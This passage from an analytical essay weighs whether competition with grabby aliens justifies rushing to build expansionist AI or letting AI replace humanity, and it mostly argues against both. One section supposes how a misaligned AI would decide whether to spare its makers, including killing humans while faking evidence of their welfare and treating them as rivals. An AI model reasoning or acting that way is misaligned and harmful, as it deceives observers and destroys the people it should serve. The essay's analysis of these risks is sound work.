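A small loss of territory might still matter if it meant losing a war. The most frightening version of the defence argument is the dark forest, in which civilizations hide and strike first because they suspect each other. This is Naudé's first reason for fearing alien AI. The name comes from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, in which every civilization puts its own survival first and keeps growing, while the amount of matter stays the same. Each has to guess what the others believe about its intentions, and a less advanced neighbour may suddenly improve its technology and become a threat.

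The reasoning takes the form of a game in which a civilization that has discovered another can attack, reveal itself or do nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour will eventually destroy you if you leave it alone. Let *q* be the chance that attacking gets you destroyed, perhaps because the attack fails or reveals your position to somebody else. If you care only about survival, you should attack whenever *p* is greater than *q*. When attacks require few resources, are reliable and are hard to trace, *q* is close to zero, so even a slight suspicion of the neighbour is enough reason to attack. That suspicion is also justified, because the neighbour can reason the same way about you.

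But the game needs players close enough to find and attack each other, and the grabby aliens model makes that unlikely. Hanson and colleagues estimate that if quiet civilizations last a million years on average, there must be more than ten million of them for every grabby one before we should expect even one other civilization to be active in our galaxy now. Anyone who accepts that ratio and believes in a galaxy full of hidden hunters must also believe that fewer than one civilization in ten million ever becomes grabby, which is a very bad sign for any plan to settle the universe with AI.

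Hidden hunters may also not stay hidden. *Beware General Visible Prey* (Hanson, 2015) considers a civilization that sends out self-copying probes to destroy any other civilizations that appear. Hanson expects such probes to occasionally try switching to rapid growth where they seem to control enough space. Once one attempt succeeds, competing hunters would have little chance of stopping it. The successful hunters would become a grabby civilization, which we should be able to see if it spread slowly enough.

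Suppose there is a hidden civilization nearby anyway, and its lead over us is equally likely to be anything up to a billion years. The chance that the lead is less than a century is one in ten million. It is almost certainly at least many thousands of years, and probably hundreds of millions, so finishing our AI a few decades sooner would not make us an equal match in a conflict.

Haste could even provoke an attack. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, warn that aliens might strike an expanding civilization pre-emptively, to protect themselves or others. They think the early phase of expansion is the most dangerous, because a civilization becomes harder to destroy as it spreads. This warning also assumes that aliens are near enough to notice us and act, in which case rapid, visible expansion is likely to provoke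 them. Without such neighbors, there is no nearby rival to hurry against.

### War where two civilizations meet

Grabby civilizations are a different kind of opponent because the model predicts we will meet them only after a very long time. In *An Alien War Nightmare*, Hanson guesses that a grabby civilization gets close to the best possible technology within a few million years. If so, two civilizations that meet after 488 million years would have similar weapons, even if one had started a century or a hundred thousand years later.

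Hanson expects whichever side has more military resources near the point of conflict to win there. Beams fired from far away can't change course, so they are useful only against targets whose future positions are predictable. A sensible defender would keep important resources moving unpredictably and stay away from stars that an enemy might be able to make explode.

Sending reinforcements would be hard because large stocks of weapons or fuel cannot regrow on arrival as the tiny seeds of an expansion do. Hanson suspects that sending them faster than about 2% of lightspeed could take a ruinous amount of energy, unless the receiving end can recover it efficiently. But even 2% may be fast enough for an invader to take a neighbour's entire territory, because it would have roughly a hundred billion years before the expansion of the universe separated the galaxy clusters for good.

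The preparations for war that Hanson fears could use up much or even most of a civilization's resources if five conditions hold together:

- Civilizations plan for the very long term.
- They can move military resources quickly and cheaply, but cannot easily turn them back to civilian use.
- Defence has only a small advantage over attack.
- Governments are strong enough to tax the interior and send the proceeds to the border.
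- Governments are too weak to stop their own side from fleeing or surrendering when the enemy has overwhelming force.

The third condition is doubtful. Sandberg assumes that advanced civilizations can convert matter into energy, and points out that a defender could then destroy its resources instead of handing them over. An invader that wanted those resources would use more in the attack than it gained. The threat works only if invaders believe it, and it would not deter those with another aim, such as eliminating a rival.

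None of the five conditions concerns the year in which a civilization first builds AI. The ability to cooperate over enormous distances matters much more, and a rushed AI whose copies diverge or fight each other would be bad at it. Alliances could also matter, because where three territories meet, any two civilizations can combine against the third. Hanson therefore expects each to try to seem similar to the others. He also suggests that a quiet civilization could help grabby ones keep the peace by sending messages to both sides before they meet. Humanity might therefore have some influence on a border war even if it didn't expand.

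### Would an AI spare its makers?

Competition with aliens might make even a misaligned AI less dangerous to us. An AI that expects to meet other civilizations has to consider how they will judge it. If it has killed its makers, they may conclude that it will betray anyone weaker than itself, and refuse to trade or ally with it. Keeping humans alive and well would be evidence of restraint, and would take very little of the AI's resources. Killing us is also irreversible, so an AI unsure about what it will meet has a reason to wait. Even if the AI isn't confident that aliens exist, a small chance of a hostile reception may justify using so few resources to keep us alive.

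The strength of this reason depends partly on how the AI makes decisions. If it considers only the effects of its actions, it will spare us only if it expects other civilizations to find out and care. It might also reason that AIs elsewhere face the same choice and think in much the same way, so sparing its makers makes it more likely that those AIs spare theirs. That would give it another reason to spare us if it hoped to live among AIs that show restraint towards weaker parties.

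The ease of treating humans well also weakens the argument, because a gesture that takes almost no resources is poor evidence of good character. Aliens might care as little about how an AI treats humans as most governments care about how their allies treat livestock. They might be able to inspect the AI's workings directly, in which case they would learn little more from its treatment of us. If they couldn't check on our welfare, the AI could kill us and fake the evidence. It might also see living humans as a threat, since we could build a second AI to compete with it.

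Sparing us might also mean only keeping a small captive population, or storing human genomes and recreating a few people when the AI needed them, since the first meeting with aliens is perhaps hundreds of millions of years away. So the argument gives some reason to think a misaligned AI would not wipe us out, but much less reason to think it would leave us with lives worth having. It gives no reason to hurry, because an AI built a century later would have the same incentive to spare us.

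## Whether our AI would use the resources better than aliens, and whether that could justify replacing humanity

If grabby aliens are on their way, they will take most of the space that humanity never claims. The *refill share* is the fraction of humanity's reachable resources that aliens would take if humanity never expanded. A high refill share helps the argument for expansionist AI because it makes the competition real, but it also means that little would go unused if we stayed at home. The argument then depends on premise 4, that it would be worse for aliens to hold the galaxies than for us or our AI to hold them.

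### How much aliens would take

Nobody knows how common space-faring civilizations are, so an estimate of the refill share must average over many possibilities. Nearly everything we leave stays empty if there is far less than one civilization in the region our descendants could reach, while neighbours take nearly all of it if there are many. One method weights each case by its probability multiplied by how much our decisions would matter in it. With this weighting, Tristan Cook's simulations of grabby civilizations give a refill share of about 84%, and earlier, more conservative modelling by Lukas Finnveden gives roughly 64 to 70%.

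These high figures depend on *evidential decision theory*, under which people should choose the act that would be the best news, counting what it reveals about the choices of others who think like them. In a big enough universe, exact copies of us live far out of reach and decide whatever we decide. Crowded worlds contain more of these copies, so those worlds get more weight. The weight stops rising once civilizations are so common that each gets a small territory and few of them see an empty sky. Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of an act count, so the copies add no weight. Our choices then matter most if we are alone, because our descendants would get the largest territory, so the refill share is low.

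Someone who rejects evidential reasoning should plan mainly for a universe without competitors, so they have little reason to race anyone. But anyone who accepts it should expect aliens to use most of the resources we leave.

The 84% figure also doesn't account for two factors. Aliens would reach our galaxies later than we would, after more of the stars had burned out, which lowers the true figure. On the other hand, Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and a second intelligent species might evolve here and expand in our place. That could happen after a pandemic that killed only humans, but probably not if an AI kept control of the planet.

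### Would aliens do worse?

Some people who study the refill share suspect that other civilizations would produce about as much value from each galaxy as ours would. One speculative guess is 95 to 99% as much. This similarity hypothesis rests mainly on ignorance. The far future is so uncertain that learning whether a civilization descends from humans or aliens should barely change how good we expect it to be. If we assume a more cautious 90% and a refill share of 84%, other civilizations would produce about three quarters of the value of human expansion if we didn't expand.

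The forum post *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* suggests that humans value fun and learning because both helped our ancestors, and that evolution may have given aliens similar tastes. This is weak evidence that aliens would use the resources well, since evolution also produced parasites and infanticide.

An obvious reply to the similarity hypothesis is that we can steer the human future but not the alien one. Our future might turn out wonderful or terrible, and people alive now can make a good outcome more likely. That is a good reason to work on the human future, but it doesn't show that aliens would do worse on average, since they presumably have reformers of their own. The reply also counts against handing over to an AI whose aims we failed to set, because once it had taken over, humans would have no more influence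 over its galaxies than over those of aliens.

### Misaligned AI compared with extinction

Suppose the space humanity could have held is worth 1 if held by AI that shares human aims, *a* if held by aliens, *m* if held by misaligned AI, and 0 if empty. If humanity dies out and leaves no AI behind, aliens take 84% of that space, so the outcome is worth 0.84*a*. If a misaligned AI replaces us and keeps all of it, the outcome is worth *m*. A misaligned successor is therefore worse than extinction with no successor whenever *m* is below 0.84*a*.

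The table shows what follows if the AI does nothing of value with its space, so that *m* is 0.

| Value of alien-held space (*a*) | Value left after extinction | Benefit of preventing the AI takeover, relative to preventing extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 6.3 times as large |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.7 times as large |
| 0 | 0 | the same |
| −0.5 | −0.42 | 0.7 times as large |

A commenter under the same forum post used Finnveden's figures to estimate that replacement by the AI would lose about three times as much value as extinction. The commenter assumed that aliens are as good as humans, that space settled by the AI is worth no more than empty space, and that whoever settles a region first can hold it. If aliens would settle 70% of the space that humanity would otherwise have settled, extinction loses 30% of the value, while replacement by the AI loses all of it. The commenter noted that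 the ratio is smaller for anyone who values aliens less or the AI more.

The case in the last row of the table would favour a misaligned successor, because if aliens would fill space with suffering, even an AI that creates nothing of value does some good by keeping them out. But nobody has evidence that aliens are that bad, and there is some reason to expect misaligned AI to be worse than aliens. A comment under Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023) points out that evolved aliens have been through natural selection and a long cultural history, whereas misaligned AI could have almost any values. The same commenter adds that some alien civilizations will be misaligned AIs that escaped their makers, which lowers *a*.

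That last point gives the expansionist a better argument. Suppose every civilization, ours included, has a 50% chance of building AI that shares its makers' aims, that such AI is equally good everywhere, and that AI without those aims is worthless. Space settled by aliens is then worth 0.5 on average. If humanity never expands, the expected value is 0.84 × 0.5, or 0.42. If we build the AI, it is 0.5. Building the AI therefore adds only 0.08, and it exposes humanity to a 50% chance of losing control of its future. If careful work raised our odds from 50% to 60%, it would add 0.10, which is more than the gain from building the AI in the first place.

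Not every AI catastrophe would stop aliens from expanding into our region of space. An AI might destroy humanity before it could survive without us, or it might have no interest in other stars. Other civilizations would then settle the space we would have used, much as they would if a pandemic had wiped us out.

### What a race would favour

Even an AI that starts with good aims may not keep them. Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes colonists a million years from now, near the edge of a wave spreading from Earth. Technology has stopped improving, everyone has much the same equipment, and no central government can reach the frontier. Each colony launches seeds, between a pollen grain and a battleship in size, to start new colonies.

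Colonies that spend resources on anything but expansion fall behind. After enough rounds of colonization, the leading edge contains only colonists who allow themselves almost no luxuries, use up each stop as fast as they can, and ignore what happens to it afterwards. Hanson thinks they could still find value and happiness in such lives. He gave his assumptions at least a 5% chance of fitting at least 5% of our descendants. This scenario involves no aliens, so all the pressure comes from rivalry among colonists from Earth.

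Buhler generalizes the idea, arguing that values that favour expansion will be more common among whoever ends up holding the most space. This selection can happen within a civilization or between civilizations. Buhler expects selection within a civilization to be much stronger, unless the civilization fixes its values early, because competing groups within it have far more room to vary. The best objection, which Buhler also raises, is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with happy people would spread nearly as fast as agents who want only to spread, because they would take resources first and make people happy later.

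The strength of the selection also depends on the number of rounds. Hanson assumed that no seed could reliably and quickly cross a million light-years in one trip. But a civilization that spreads between galaxies at half the speed of light probably needs seeds that can. In 488 million years it would spread about 244 million light-years, which takes 244 jumps of a million light-years or about 24 million hops of ten light-years. Selection has far fewer chances to work over 244 jumps, especially on machines that copy their goals accurately.

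Strong selection would undermine premise 4, because our frontier and the aliens' would come to resemble each other, and it would matter little which of them held a given galaxy. If selection is weak, we can keep up without abandoning good aims, because they are hardly a handicap. The argument for a ruthless successor works only if selection is strong enough that we would lose races by keeping good aims, but weak enough that the ruthless AI we build instead would still be better than the aliens.

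In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that powerful civilizations or other beings may already share norms, and that any superintelligence we build should be a good citizen among them. If so, taking galaxies merely to keep aliens out of them could be wrong in itself. Nobody knows whether this "cosmic host" exists or what it would want, so the idea offers little practical guidance. But it shows that premise 4 assumes whatever aliens gain is our loss.

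### The people who want a successor

Successionism is the view that it would be good or right for AI to replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", held in New York in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Some guests instead preferred to merge with machines or upgrade the human species. One researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on.

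The organizer, AI market researcher Daniel Faggella, compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it further and produce forms of bliss and moral value we can't imagine. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, appeals instead to a drive in the universe towards more intelligent systems. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to switch off a child who did the wrong thing, and adds that he sees nothing "sacred" in human DNA.

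None of these arguments involves competition from aliens, and Faggella's fits badly with it. He says the flame may be the rarest thing in the universe, but if grabby civilizations already hold close to half of the universe, it may exist in millions of galaxies, and nobody needs to risk humanity to save it. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk came closer to the expansionist position. He called spreading superintelligence "to the stars" a great success for a "biological bootloader" (a bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one), but he didn't mention rivals either. People who fear aliens and people who welcome an AI heir mostly make separate arguments, and anyone who combines them has to defend both.

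### Bias, children and generations

Successionists argue that if an AI could think, suffer and care about others, it would be prejudice to count its interests for less because it runs on silicon. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for resisting the idea that digital minds should take over. The charge is fair against people who think no machine could ever matter morally. But equal moral standing wouldn't entitle AIs to take humanity's place, just as rejecting racism doesn't imply that one people may replace another, even if the newcomers would be happier.

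The appeal to prejudice also assumes that the AI is conscious, since otherwise there would be nobody to be prejudiced against. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a successor that makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and exists mainly as an expanding cloud of tiny robots. Such a successor might not be conscious at all. In the earlier calculation, *m* could be zero however capable the AI was, and its ability to settle galaxies would not be evidence otherwise.

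The comparison with children is similar to Hanson's claim that AIs are our descendants. It gives some reason to grant AIs independence and a share of the future. Sutton's button is a harder case than it looks, though, because societies restrain grown children who try to kill people. Parents also accept that their children will outlive them without accepting that the children may kill them.

A related reply is that every generation gets replaced anyway, so it shouldn't matter whether the replacements are biological. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will probably be dead in 120 years, and our great-grandchildren may hold values that would appal us. Part of the answer is that generations overlap. The old raise the young, nearly every family can take part, and nobody has to die early to make room. This is a good objection to a violent or sudden takeover, but a weaker one to a slow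 takeover in which people freely chose to have fewer children and left more and more to machines they loved and trusted. Anyone who objects to that needs a reason why humanity should continue, beyond the interests of the people alive at the time.

### Who may decide

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay mainly about why the idea of replacing humanity with AI spreads, Jan Kulveit accepts that some future humanity might want to hand over to AI. Kulveit argues that people could first become much wiser, individually and together, and that a handover they then chose would be very different from one that competition forced on us. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so Kulveit thinks the main ways to replace humanity now are force and trickery. Kulveit also argues that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might come later, and that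 we understand consciousness and value so poorly that we might destroy something irreplaceable without knowing what it was.

Kulveit adds that extinction would betray the ancestors who struggled to get us here. This is the least convincing of the objections, since we often ignore our ancestors' wishes about religion and marriage. The argument from irreversibility is much stronger, because if humanity declines to hand over to AI this century, it can still do so in the next, but it can't reverse its own extinction. A permanent ban on AI would also bind later generations, though they could repeal it.

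AI could replace humans as rulers without killing them. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. The employee did not prefer this outcome, but thought it better than everyone dying and saw no alternative once superintelligence exists. Teslo objects that such a future leaves people little room to govern themselves. The same objection applies to an AI built to protect us from aliens if nobody can remove it from power.

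Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the new term understates the problem. Many people in Silicon Valley reject a takeover by separate machines but want to upload their own minds or otherwise become "posthuman", and Torres expects ordinary humans to die out then too. Some of these people say the two could coexist, but Torres finds this implausible because posthumans would have no use for us and would want the resources we were using up.

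The point about resources is weak for a civilization that holds trillions of stars, because it could leave one for humanity. It is stronger for the first decades on a crowded Earth, before anyone has settled other stars. Torres is right that successors' human origin doesn't settle whether people have consented to being replaced. A few thousand uploaded billionaires who set out to claim stars before the aliens would have no more authority to displace everyone else than an AI would.

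In a reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence, the statistician Olle Häggström objects to the gamble itself and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who was 58 at the time, wrote about the chance of being killed by AI before the age of 65. In Bostrom's argument, people facing that risk at least get a chance of longer lives, whereas any benefits from competing with grabby aliens would arrive hundreds of millions of years after their deaths.

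Eight billion people will never all agree, and a decision to wait also affects everyone, so consent can't require unanimity. But societies usually demand more agreement for decisions that are larger and harder to undo. Replacing humanity is the extreme case in both respects, and no government has held a vote on it.

### Tiny probabilities of vast gains

Someone might answer that the stakes are too large for such scruples. At the low end of the model's range, a grabby civilization gets about 10 trillion stars. If each is worth as much as the Sun and everyone around it, a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining them all has an expected value of 10,000 solar systems like ours, so a person who only maximized expected value would trade everyone on Earth for that chance.

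Philosophers call this way of deciding *fanaticism*, and most people take the conclusion as proof that something has gone wrong, though it is hard to say what. Ignoring every probability below some cutoff, for example, would let people split one large risk into many small ones and ignore them all. Still, the trade depends on a guess about the odds, and nobody can check that guess. Someone else could invent an equally small chance that our probes would destroy a better civilization, and the two would cancel out.

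Even an expected-value calculation doesn't favour haste here. With a meeting time of 488 million years, a century's delay would lose us about 3 million of the 10 trillion stars, while one percentage point of extra risk would lose us 100 billion in expectation.

The multiplication supports replacing humanity even less, because leaving us the Sun would mean giving up only one star. Human rules that slowed expansion would lose more stars. An AI that expanded 1% more slowly than its neighbours would lose about 1.5% of its territory, or 150 billion stars. Someone who cared about those stars would have a reason to loosen the rules for distant probes, but they could do that without removing anyone from Earth.
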